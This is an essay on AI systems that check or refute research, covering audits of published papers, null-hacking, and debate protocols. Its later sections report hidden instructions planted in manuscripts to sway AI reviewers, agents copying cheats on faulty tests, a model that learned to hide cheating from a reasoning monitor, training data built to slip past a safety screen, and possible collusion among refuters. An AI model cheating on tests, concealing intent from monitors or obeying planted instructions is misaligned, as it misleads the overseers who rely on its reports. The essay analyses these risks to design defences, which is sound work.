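Mathematicians can often settle such questions themselves. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged mistakes in five of them, and all five were real. One was in a 2023 paper that Castillo-Ramirez had co-written, in a section whose main calculation had seemed doubtful for some time. This result is encouraging, but a checker whose flags are right only 60% of the time would still get five out of five about once in 13 attempts.

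An objection can also be correct but matter little. In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, gives the results of a search for counterexamples in preprints.

| Result of the search | 656 preprints from before August 2026 | 137 preprints from August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample found | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Literal gap, but the intended meaning is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
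| Error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| A central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

The search found a counterexample in nearly two-thirds of the older preprints, but only about one in 11 of those had a central claim that needed reworking. For example, a theorem about all finite groups might fail for the group with one element, which the author can fix by adding the word "nontrivial" without affecting the rest of the paper. Reporting the gap helps the author, and it becomes a false refutation only if the refuter says the theorem is beyond repair. Running the counterexample doesn't prevent this error, because the counterexample does work, so somebody still has to judge whether the claim can be repaired.

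The newer preprints did much better. Gehrunger writes that many colleagues now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them, which may be the reason.

AI reviewers seem prone to both faults. *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI*, a talk from August 2026, lists misreading details and overemphasizing minor issues among their weaknesses. The text-only referees who objected to corrected drafts almost as often as to broken ones also had trouble telling harmless weaknesses from fatal ones.

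### Faulty tests

A benchmark grader that marks a model's answer wrong is rather like a refuter. Sous (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists recheck answers marked wrong on six widely used physics benchmarks. In most of the cases they audited, the problem was the grader, the reference solution or an ambiguous question. After corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics questions of one benchmark, HLE, and from 61.0% to 87.2% on another, CMT-Benchmark. The physicists also dropped some flawed questions, so the scores before and after don't cover exactly the same questions.

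Agents that try to reproduce papers can produce false refutations in a similar way. 程浅 reports that in July 2026 an American company set agents to reproduce the 168 papers chosen for talks at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Among the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims, the agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in only 34. 程浅 counts the other 58 as impossible to reproduce, but some attempts failed because files were missing or software libraries had changed, and four papers relied on models no longer available. A missing file is a flaw in a paper, but it isn't evidence that the paper's conclusion is false. Some of the other discrepancies were more serious. One paper said its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the version its authors released had trained 6.31%.

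The same problem arises in experiments on living things, even when no software is involved. *Replicability and Reproducibility in Comparative Psychology* points out that a failed replication can mean that the original finding was spurious, that the two studies used different methods, or that the replication missed a real effect.

### Making an effect disappear

A researcher who wants a positive result can try several analyses and report only the ones that worked. *Degrees of Freedom in Planning, Running, Analyzing, and Reporting Psychological Studies* describes how readers then cannot see the choices behind the published number. In 2018 the psychologist John Protzko named the opposite practice *null-hacking*, which means trying analyses until an effect stops being statistically significant. The choices that make this possible are called *replicator degrees of freedom*, which *Replicability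 of simulation studies for the investigation of statistical methods* defines as the flexibility involved in replicating a study.

Null-hacking is usually easier than p-hacking. Suppose an effect doesn't exist and a researcher tries five independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. If the effect is real and each analysis has an 80% chance of detecting it, a common target when researchers plan a study, a refuter who tries five has a 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, chance of at least one non-significant result. Both figures would be lower in practice because analyses of the same data aren't independent.

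The refuter may need only one attempt to wrongly refute a result. If a study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, leaving out half of the participants, perhaps by studying only one age group, lowers that chance to about 51%.

Christopher Bryan, David Yeager and Joseph O'Brien applied the idea to a real dispute in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate* (2019). An earlier study had found that people were more likely to vote after answering questions about "being a voter" than after questions about "voting". A larger replication found no such effect. Bryan and colleagues reanalysed the replication's data and argued that choices in its design and analysis had hidden a real effect. They also argued that preregistration does not solve the problem, because a replicator can commit in advance to a plan that is unlikely to detect an effect. But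 Bryan had led the original study, and the reanalysis gave him and his colleagues their own chance to choose the analysis they preferred.

### Two agents with opposite orders

In Fa and Culjak's experiment, one agent was told to find a link between vitamin D and depression, another was told to find none, and both succeeded. GPT-5.2 wrote their prompts, which specified many of the important choices.

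| | Agent told to find a link | Agent told to find none |
|---|---|---|
| Survey weights, which make the sample represent the population | Required | Left out of the main analysis |
| Sample | All adults with the necessary data | Adults, with further restrictions such as college graduates only |
| Adjustments | Age, sex, ethnicity, income, education, body mass, season and possibly smoking | Age, sex and possibly ethnicity |
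| If the first result is unwelcome | Try one more weighted analysis and report both | Try one more unweighted analysis and report both |

The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether agents find convenient analyses without help, but it shows how easily an operator can get a desired answer with instructions that each look reasonable. The second prompt also contained a mistake. It told the agent to support the hypothesis that vitamin D "is not associated with higher depressive symptom burden", which would be true even if vitamin D were associated with fewer symptoms, as the first agent had found.

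The second agent's confidence interval was about 2.4 times as wide as the first agent's on the same scale. If the first agent's estimate were exactly right, an analysis as imprecise as the second agent's would fail to reach significance about 64% of the time.

Fa and Culjak propose a *falsification-first* standard for research that agents help to produce without new experiments. Every claim should come with evidence that somebody tried to refute it. The agent that wrote the analysis, or a reviewer's agent, would suggest other explanations and run checks. The result should fail these checks if it came from confounding (a third factor, such as income, that affects both things under study), a skewed sample, bad measurement or an arbitrary choice. Journals would require an analysis package that reviewers can run, and would encourage reviewers to use agents to attack the main claim. Fa and Culjak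 argue that researchers used to have an excuse for skipping such checks, because each one took time, but that agents have removed that excuse.

Their own experiment seems at first to count against this. The second agent was in effect a refuter of the first agent's claim, and it had the data and ran a test. A journal that accepted its output as a successful refutation would have rejected the claim for no good reason. If refutations take almost no effort to attempt, null-hacked ones do too.

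The proposal, though, is limited to checks that would expose a particular fault, which is close to Mayo's idea of a severe test. The second agent's analysis does not qualify because it dropped the adjustments for income and body mass. Those adjustments protect against confounding, so an analysis without them could not show that confounding had produced the first result. The experiment is a good argument against requiring just any attempt at refutation. Fa and Culjak do not say who would decide which attempts count.

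A better refuter would have changed the first agent's choices one at a time to see which mattered. Four decisions with two reasonable options each give only 16 possible analyses, so an agent could run and report them all, which statisticians call a multiverse analysis. If the link appeared in 15 of the 16, the one exception would be weak evidence against it.

Even that would not show whether vitamin D prevents depression. Fa and Culjak think agents' findings in empirical science should count only as hypotheses until an experiment confirms them. By the same rule, a refutation that rests only on reanalysing old data is also a hypothesis.

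### 872 errors in astrophysics

In November 2026 the physicist and entrepreneur Casey Handmer posted an AI audit of astrophysics that reported 872 major errors in published papers. Greg Durrett replied on November 19 with *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026). Durrett is a computer scientist, so Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, looked at several of the alleged errors in papers he knew.

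Handmer's announcement said the project had indexed about 150,000 papers and audited 50,000. Durrett points out that most of those 50,000 got only a shallow screen for things like plagiarism, retractions and leftover chatbot text, and that this screen found very little. Claude Opus 5.5 checked 659 papers in detail, the 200 most cited and 459 added later. All 872 errors come from those 659 papers, about 1.3 per paper.

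The first item on the list concerns a 2015 paper by Ma, Hopkins and colleagues on the *mass–metallicity relation*, the tendency of more massive galaxies to contain a larger share of elements heavier than helium. They simulated how this relation changed over the history of the universe and reported that the simulations matched observations.

Astronomers estimate a distant galaxy's composition from the relative brightness of certain colours in its light, using a formula called a calibration. Different calibrations can give quite different answers for the same galaxy. If astronomers used one calibration for nearby galaxies and another for distant ones, which they see as they were long ago, part of the apparent change in composition over time could come from switching formulas. The audit objected that the agreement between simulation and observation depended on mixing calibrations in this way.

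This is a sensible worry, and other papers had raised it. Torrey co-wrote one of the papers that the audit cited against Ma and colleagues, so he had no obvious reason to protect them. He thought the claim that the simulations matched the observations was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and not an error. He also criticised the audit's proposed correction as barely readable and heavily reliant on a single calibration, PP04. Astronomers generally avoid relying on any one calibration because each is uncertain.

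Durrett calls many of the 872 items AI errors. That seems a little strong for this item, since the audit found a real weakness and then exaggerated it. The item belongs with the true but harmless objections. Torrey's examples also can't show what share of the 872 are wrong, because he chose papers he knew and looked at only a few. Handmer does not seem to have answered the criticism.

### The audit of Saez and Zucman's papers

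Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, economists at the University of California, Berkeley, study inequality, tax evasion and taxes on wealth. In October 2026 an anonymous author published *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*, an AI audit of 138 papers. It alleges 2,035 problems, 147 of them serious enough to change a headline number.

The audit's author describes a procedure with many of the safeguards that help refuters. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each examined every paper without seeing the other's work. They recomputed the main numbers from the economists' own files, checked what the cited sources said and questioned the assumptions behind each conclusion. A third agent then tried to refute every alleged problem, discarded those it refuted and looked for problems that both auditors had missed. The author doesn't mention another agent checking the problems that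 the third one added.

One allegation concerns Tippet and Zucman's 2026 working paper on a British minimum tax on fortunes above £100 million. The tax would cover the gap between 2% of a household's wealth and the income tax it already pays. According to the audit, the paper assumes that these households already pay 0.2% of their wealth, while the study it cites assumes 1.2% for those worth between £100 million and £1 billion. The audit concludes that the tax would raise about £8 billion a year instead of £10 billion. A reader can check the allegation by opening the cited study. Many other allegations concern whether an assumption is reasonable, which is harder to settle.

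Of the larger problems with a clear direction, 97% "overstate the paper's claim." The audit's table lists 703 problems that made a claim look too strong and 19 that made one look too weak. On whether the rich pay low tax rates, 45 problems made a claim look too strong and none made one look too weak.

The imbalance might come from the economists. Researchers who expect a result may check a number more carefully when it doesn't support that result, and the errors they miss will then tend to favour it. This can happen to honest researchers of any political view.

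But the imbalance might also come from the search. An agent that probes the assumptions behind a conclusion will naturally look for reasons to think the conclusion goes too far. The grading could have increased the imbalance. The third agent graded problems by how far they undermined the paper's headline claim, and an error that made the claim too weak does not undermine it in the usual sense. Some of these errors may have been graded "minor", and the 97% excludes minor problems. The auditors did sometimes note points in the economists' favour. In a paper on Scandinavian holding companies, for example, they said that a missing correction to the American figures would probably strengthen the argument.

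The ratio of 703 to 19 is about 37 to 1. If the real errors were evenly split between overstatements and understatements, the audit must have been about 37 times as likely to report an overstatement as an understatement. That would be an extreme bias, though possible if the agents hardly looked for understatements. If four in five real errors were overstatements, the bias would need to be only about nine to one.

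Running the same audit on economists who hold the opposite view would help. Gerald Auten and David Splinter, for instance, estimate that top incomes in the United States have risen much less than Saez and Zucman's work suggests. If 97% of Auten and Splinter's larger errors also favoured their own claims, the figure would not be evidence that Saez and Zucman are unusual. It would still be unclear whether economists in general overstate their claims or the agents look only for overstatements.

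Researchers could separate those two explanations by seeding some of the papers with equal numbers of errors that strengthen the claims and errors that weaken them. Suppose the audit found 80% of the planted errors that strengthened a claim and 20% of those that weakened one. Correcting for this would turn the 703 and 19 into about 879 and 95, so 90% of the errors would overstate the claims. The economists' errors would still lean toward overstatement, but less than the audit reported.

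Tyler Cowen, the economist who had earlier written about AI-checked economics papers, publicised the audit on October 28 in a post with the same title. He called the audit thorough and said that the audited work and the policy arguments built on it needed "a radical revaluation" (Cowen 2026).

*The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* (Kelkar, 2026) collects the responses. Zucman called the episode a hit job and described Cowen as a "merchant of doubt". Kelkar interprets the "hit job" charge as aimed mainly at Cowen's promotion of the audit. Zucman also said that researchers had scrutinised the work for years in journals and at conferences, and that its code and data were public. That gives reason to expect that others have found the most obvious errors, but it doesn't refute any particular allegation.

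The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. was more hopeful about such audits. He argues that AI has made it very cheap to check published research and that a "replication revolution" is coming. He also thinks that people who check others' work must let others check theirs. The anonymous author had not, and Pielke thought this was reason enough to ignore the audit.

Shreeharsh Kelkar, who also works at Berkeley, expects cheap audits to help when researchers cooperate and to do harm when they are opponents. Between opponents, he fears an endless exchange of papers and replications that persuades nobody, and he thinks this dispute achieved nothing. He also notes that the auditor shared no data or code. His essay links to an earlier version of the audit, so the auditor had revised it at least once by mid-November.

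### Checking the refuters

A plan fixed in advance works best against null-hacking. A refuter that has to name its test and the outcome that would count against the result can't switch to a more convenient analysis later. With agents, the plan must also set the number of runs, since an operator could start 20 and publish only the one in which the agent found a problem. The dispute over voting shows that somebody should also check that the planned test has a good chance of detecting the effect. A plan is less useful for an open-ended search such as Handmer's, where nobody knows beforehand what errors will turn up.

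Public code lets other people find faulty tests and mistaken calculations. With it, Zucman could have rerun the audit's calculation of a disputed number and seen where it differed from his own. But the final code doesn't show which analyses a refuter tried and abandoned. Fa and Culjak told both of their agents to log every analytic choice, and operators could require the same of any refuter with almost no extra effort. An automatic record of each run would be even better, because an agent can leave things out of its own log.

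A *positive control* is a case in which a working test should find something. Before reporting that vitamin D has no link with depression, the second agent could have made many artificial copies of the data, each containing a link of known size, and counted how often its analysis detected the link. It would have learned that the analysis usually missed a link as small as the one in dispute. A test should also be tried on sound work. For example, a benchmark's designers can give the grader solutions that physicists have already approved and count how many it rejects.

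The author is often the best person to spot a misreading, so a right of reply helps most with mistaken and harmless objections. But at an hour each, answering all 2,035 alleged problems would take about a year of full-time work, while answering the 147 most serious ones would take less than four weeks. The curl maintainers had a similar problem with reports that took much longer to debunk than to write. A refuter should therefore have to rank its objections and submit the most serious ones first. Authors have their own reasons to dismiss good objections, so someone else should make the final decision.

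Pielke's demand that refutations face the same scrutiny as results applies to all four kinds of mistake. One way to meet it is to have another agent attack the refutation, as the audit of Saez and Zucman's papers did. In Agarwal's work, refuters unanimously rejected a finding of a real software flaw, and an agent that looked for ways around an objection recovered it. But the second agent can share the refuter's mistake about what a field considers an error, and most of Torrey's objections to the astrophysics audit concerned mistakes of that kind.

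Experts can't review every objection in a large audit, but they can estimate its precision, the share of objections that are correct, from a random sample. For example, they could rule on 50 of the 872 astrophysics items, drawn at random. If they upheld 25, the audit's precision would probably lie between about 37% and 63%, meaning that roughly 320 to 550 of the alleged errors would be real. An auditor could commission such a review before announcing a total.

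## How refuters are deceived or game their task

A refuter can make honest mistakes, but authors can also mislead it, and it can look for ways to earn its reward without finding the errors that matter. Researchers have caught authors misleading the agents that check their work and have reproduced this deception in experiments. There is less evidence that refuters game their task, and some worries about them are so far supported only by argument.

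### Papers with no experiments behind them

*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) had an agent running on GPT-5 write machine-learning papers without doing any experiments. The agent invented results and presented them persuasively, for example by exaggerating how much a new method improved on older ones. Three OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, then reviewed the papers. To set two realistic pass marks, the researchers had first asked these models to score 200 real submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The stricter mark gave the acceptance rate closest to the conference's own 32%. Submissions that reached the looser mark had at least an even chance of acceptance by the human reviewers.

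Depending on the style of persuasion, the AI reviewers accepted 32 to 67% of the fabricated papers at the stricter acceptance threshold and 49 to 82% at the looser one. At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern about 31 to 52% of the papers. o3 raised most of these concerns but still gave a passing score to 26 to 52% of the papers it flagged. In most cases the other two models passed a larger share of the papers they flagged, but they flagged so few that their percentages are based on a handful of papers.

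Jiang and colleagues then told the reviewers to look for fabrication while they reviewed. In a test with 50 real and 50 fabricated papers, the share flagged with a concern rose from 57% to 86%, but the share accepted at the stricter threshold also rose, from 28% to 44%. Some of the extra acceptances may have been real papers that deserved it. Still, the models plainly did not factor their own objections into their scores. Jiang and colleagues recommend a rule that a flagged paper can't be accepted unless a senior reviewer overrides the flag. This rule would not stop fabricated papers that the reviewers fail to flag, and senior reviewers would have to spend time on every false flag.

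The flags did a poor job of separating fabricated papers from real ones. When o3 only had to say whether a paper contained fabricated or unsupported work, without writing a review, it flagged 98% of the fabricated papers and 84% of the real ones. Rejecting every flagged paper would leave only about nine of the 100 papers, eight of them real, and would exclude the other 42 real papers.

These models are now old, and they were given only the text. A refuter that asked for the code and run logs would have found nothing to support the numbers, unless the author had faked those records too. Asking for records is therefore the natural countermeasure, though it takes computing time and requires authors to keep and share them. The writing agent, however, had no information about its reviewers and got no feedback from them. An author with that information could probably deceive them more often.

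An author can also mislead a refuter without intending to. *PseudoBench* (2026) gave seven research agents 200 pseudoscientific claims, each with supposed evidence, and told them to research each claim and write a paper supporting it. The benchmark's resistance score is 100 minus an average of the paper's quality, its faithfulness to the claim and its persuasiveness. The best agent scored 27.4. The agents' average times per paper ranged from three and a half to 14 minutes. They stuck to the original claim less closely in mathematics, where a calculation can quickly show that a claim is false, than in physics, engineering and earth science. In those three fields, a refuter often has no quick test to run either.

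### Instructions hidden in manuscripts

A language model reads a document and its own instructions as one stream of text, so it can mistake a sentence in the document for one of its instructions. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 papers on the preprint server arXiv with text, hidden from human readers, that told AI reviewers to be favourable. One author planned to withdraw their paper, and another defended the practice as a way to catch reviewers who use AI against the rules. Lin points out that such a trap needs only a neutral instruction, whereas all 18 papers asked for praise. The true number of such papers was probably higher, because authors could remove the text before posting a public copy.

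In an earlier experiment that Lin cites, injected text raised average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. In Lin's brief tests, the hidden instructions had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for criticism. This is encouraging for refuters, which are asked only for criticism, but Lin adds that more elaborate hidden instructions work better.

Publishers' policies on AI in peer review differed in July 2025. Elsevier prohibited it, while Springer Nature allowed limited use if the reviewer disclosed it. The ICML conference has since gone further, forbidding authors to hide instructions in papers and running software to detect them. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues warned in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that one offending paper could lead the conference to reject every paper by any of its authors, including senior co-authors who knew nothing about it.

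ICML's organisers also used the technique themselves, to check whether reviewers who had agreed not to use AI were using it anyway. They hid an instruction in each paper that told an AI to include in its review two phrases drawn at random from a list of 170,000. According to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), the phrases exposed 795 reviews by 506 people, and the conference rejected 497 papers that belonged to 398 of them. The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 1 in 10,000. They also admit that the method is easy to evade and may catch only careless reviewers who paste in an AI's answer unchanged.

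NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, did something similar in 2026, and many reviewers noticed. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Sören Auer found a hidden instruction in a paper, assumed its authors had put it there, and rejected the paper. Auer withdrew the objection after finding another instruction in a second paper. The conference's measure had caused a false refutation. Auer also complained that it treats reviewers as suspects.

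Lin suggests a less divisive screen, in which software compares the text stored in a file with the text visible in an image of the page. Any difference may be hidden text. An operator could also give a refuter only the visible text, though converting pages to text may garble formulas and tables. Neither method covers code, data or logs, which can also contain instructions. Giving a refuter more material helps it find errors but also gives a dishonest author more places to put instructions for it. The operator can limit the damage by withholding any permission the refuter doesn't need.

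### Practising against a fixed check

If authors can resubmit as often as they like, a flawed paper can get past a refuter that catches 90% of such papers. Suppose an author changes only the presentation each time and learns nothing from earlier rejections. If the refuter's misses are independent, the chance that at least one of ten versions gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. With 20 versions it is 88%.

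Feedback can help an author get past the refuter, since each objection shows what the refuter noticed. The author might need a new experiment to repair a fault, but can cut the sentence that revealed it in a minute. The cut may also make the fault harder to find, as with the deletions that every checker in Litvak's test missed. Balcells Obeso and colleagues demonstrated the effect of practice in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026). In a stress test, Claude, acting on instructions, eventually produced training data that passed a safety screen and still made a small model misaligned.

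Training can also teach a model to hide its cheating without anyone intending it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read a model's reasoning and detected cheating on coding tasks. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward and trained hard on it, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention in its reasoning.

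*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 230 publications and institutional records and concludes that a fixed test can overstate how reliable an AI reviewer is once authors can query the reviewer and adapt. In controlled studies, authors' agents have improved a paper's scores through repeated feedback. There is much less direct evidence of how real authors adapt after a conference changes its rules.

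An operator can limit the number of submissions or withhold the details of objections, but honest authors then lose advice that would help them fix real faults. ICML's organisers planned to let authors get comments on their drafts from an advanced AI model before the deadline. This would help honest authors, but if reviewers consulted a similar model, dishonest authors could also use it to practise getting faulty papers past review. A compromise is to share the first refuter's objections and have a different, undisclosed refuter make the final check. That refuter could compare the original and revised papers and ask why a passage had been removed. This requires a second full check, and seeing the original may steer the new refuter towards the old objections.

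### Arguments too long to refute

Sometimes a refuter knows that an argument is wrong but can't say where the error is. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano encountered this problem in 2020 while testing *debate*, a method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. In their tests, people played the debaters. To keep the judge's task small, one debater breaks its claim into parts and the other chooses which part to dispute. They repeat this until they reach something the judge can check directly.

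Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a very large number is prime, and it is really the product of two large primes. A standard test quickly shows that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors would take more computing than either debater has. The dishonest debater, who claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges and says of each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these ten statements is false, but the honest debater doesn't know which and has to guess. If it guesses wrong, it is disputing a true statement and will lose. If it guesses right, the dishonest debater divides that range into ten smaller ones and makes the same claim about each. The honest debater has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing right three times in a row.

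The judge can't just believe a debater who says there must be a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest critic can say the same about a long argument that is correct. Barnes and Christiano used the term *obfuscated arguments* for false arguments whose flaw is hard to locate. They found that dishonest debaters could construct them for the physics problems in their tests, but did not systematically check whether other experts would see through them. If a refuter finds no fault in an argument this hard to check, that is weak evidence that the argument is sound, since a false one would probably have survived too.

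*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the critic an easier job. One debater, the *prover*, still breaks the claim into parts. The other, the *estimator*, only has to say how likely the parts are to be true, separately and in combination, rather than find the false one. The prover must then choose a part and say whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that part, and a human judges the last one. In each round, the prover gains if it was right about the direction of the estimator's error and loses if it was wrong, in proportion to the size of the error.

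In the factoring example, the estimator says that each of the ten statements has a 90% chance of being true and that exactly one is false, so the number can't be prime. The prover doesn't know which statement is false either. If it picks one at random, claims that 90% is too low, and learns at once whether the statement is true, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Its average gain is zero, so the prover has nothing to gain from an argument whose flaw neither side can locate.

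The proof that this works for honest provers needs two main assumptions. The honest prover must be able to answer every question it breaks the claim into, and its argument must be *stable*. An argument is stable with constant *s* if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most

**s × ε**

Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. A quarter of those 40 would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so *s* is 4. If each supporting study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority is at most 4%. In a proof with 1,000 steps, all of them necessary, *s* is 1,000, so the conclusion could be certain to be false even if each step has only a 0.1% chance of error.

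An honest estimator can defeat a false argument whether or not the argument is stable. But it can also defeat a true argument that is unstable, which the method allows for the sake of safety. An author would therefore have to find several lines of evidence that don't all depend on the same delicate step. That may be reasonable in medicine, but it suits mathematics less well, because one long chain of reasoning may be the only proof anyone has. For mathematics, a formal proof checker would be a better test.

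The estimator could also need a lot of computing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that it needs only somewhat more than the prover, but their bound includes a factor of 2^(3q), where *q* is the number of parts in each split. This factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten. The honest prover's guaranteed reward also shrinks as the debate gets deeper. With an *s* of 4 and five levels, it is 1/4⁶, or 1/4,096, and the estimator's errors have to be smaller than that for the result to mean anything.

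All of this is theory, and trained models may not behave as the proof requires. The first version of the theorem also defined stability incorrectly. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who are now co-authors, found and fixed the error.

### Four ways to game a refuter's task

A refuter that wants credit without doing useful work has several options. Only the first has much evidence behind it.

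| Way of gaming the task | Evidence | Countermeasure | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| File many trivial objections | Observed, though often without clear intent | Limit the number, or penalize rejected objections | Refuters keep some real errors to themselves |
| Choose easy targets | Argued | Assign results at random | Some refuters lack the right expertise |
| Find only the seeded errors | Argued | Seed with real errors from past work | Such errors are scarce, and a model may remember them |
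| Spare an author who will return the favour | Argued | Pair strangers, once only, without names | The two sides can't easily discuss an objection |

Curl's maintainers received many trivial reports, and OpenAI's code critic raised more trivial objections after training. Neither case proves that anyone was gaming the task. A reporter may sincerely think a small bug is serious, and a model may object because its training rewarded longer lists, but the adjudicator has the same work to do either way.

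Refuters who choose which papers to check have an incentive to pick easy ones. Suppose an upheld objection pays $1,000. A short paper with public code costs $20 to check and gives the refuter a 50% chance of the prize, for an expected profit of $480. A long paper with restricted data costs $300 to check and gives a 20% chance, for an expected loss of $100. Refuters would skip the second paper, and readers might take the lack of objections as a sign that it is sound. The refuters' success rate would also be a poor guide to how well they would do on harder papers.

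Planted errors can also make a refuter look better than it is. If a set of papers contains 50 planted errors and 50 real ones, a refuter that has learned what planted errors look like could find all the planted ones and none of the real ones, and its recall, measured on the planted errors, would be 100%. No experiment covered here has caught a refuter doing this. Vaid's work hints, indirectly, that agents can respond differently to artificial material. Agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but copied cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. They may simply have found the experimenters' cheats less useful. A sponsor can check whether a refuter's recall on planted errors is misleading by comparing it with recall on real errors that come to light later, but that may take years.

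The last strategy is mutual silence, which requires two agents that repeatedly check each other's work. Suppose each earns $1,000 for refuting the other's result and loses $1,500 when its own is refuted. If each exposes one error, both end up $500 worse off than if they had stayed silent. They could reach this arrangement without communicating, because each could learn from experience that an objection brings one in return. Silence no longer leaves them better off if the reward is at least as large as the loss, but a larger reward also encourages false alarms. Planted errors also help, since a refuter that spares its partner will fail to report them. ICML already treats collusion between people as grounds for rejecting papers. Jiang and colleagues deliberately left collusion out of their experiment, so their results don't show whether AI authors and reviewers would try it.

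### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid tested how agents behave when they can see each other's work. In 17 experiments, agents solved programming problems that each included one faulty test, which a correct program would fail. The instructions forbade tricks to pass it. An honest agent could submit the correct program anyway or report that the test was wrong. Most experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and only 7% of its agents cheated when they worked alone.

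Agents working in teams could read a record of their teammates' submissions, which showed whether the automatic check had accepted each one. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even without an example, 33% of agents cheated in the first round when the instructions merely mentioned that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

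Some agents cheated after seeing earlier cheats, even when those cheats had been caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat. They had seen a method that passed the test, regardless of how it was labeled. In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance lowered the cheating rate from 96% to 68%.

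Agents also carried the habit over to new problems. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem, although its record was empty, compared with 32% of agents that had never seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to normal.

Vaid's agents were writing programs, not refuting results, so applying the finding to refuters is an inference. If one refuter gets credit for a trivial objection, others that see this may start filing similar objections. An operator could keep refuters' work separate, start a fresh session for each result, and delete rejected objections from any shared record rather than just label them as rejected. Vaid suggests testing whether deletion works but has not done so.

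Separating agents can also keep them from warning each other. When the record carried no labels, only 20% of agents cheated after a teammate warned them about the faulty test. Once the record listed the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the same warning. A channel for warnings is therefore worth keeping if the warnings can arrive before the adjudicator rules.

Results varied greatly by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that in another study an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking may depend on the task. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat.

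### One persuasive agent

One persuasive member can also mislead a group of refuters. Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026), in *When collaboration fails*, placed a single adversary in groups of language models that debated questions. By making confident, coherent and misleading arguments, the adversary lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40% and increased agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Adding agents, rounds of debate or simple warnings in the prompt did not reliably help. Letting the adversary choose the best of several drafts or look up supporting documents, even poor ones, could make its arguments more convincing.

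The same risk applies to an adjudicator that listens to several agents before deciding. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues found that such an agent became less accurate when it faced more adversaries, more capable peers or longer arguments.

A less accurate model can persuade other models even when none of them is adversarial. *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* counted how often each of three models cited another's reasoning when it changed its verdict. Qwen-VL cited Grok's reasoning 324 times, although Grok was among the least accurate of the three. Grok changed its own verdict in only 1.3% of cases.

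These results suggest that each refuter should file its objections before reading anyone else's. The adjudicator can keep the first verdicts and compare them with any that change after discussion. If three refuters drop an objection without citing a new test or a passage they had overlooked, the adjudicator should still rule on it. Running the refuters separately duplicates work, because several of them will find and write up the same error.

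The author may be the most persuasive agent, since it has the most information about the work and an incentive to defend the result. This is another reason to withhold the author's explanation until the refuter has filed its objections, though an operator can still supply the code and logs at the start. Without the explanation, the refuter may waste time on points that one sentence from the author would have cleared up.
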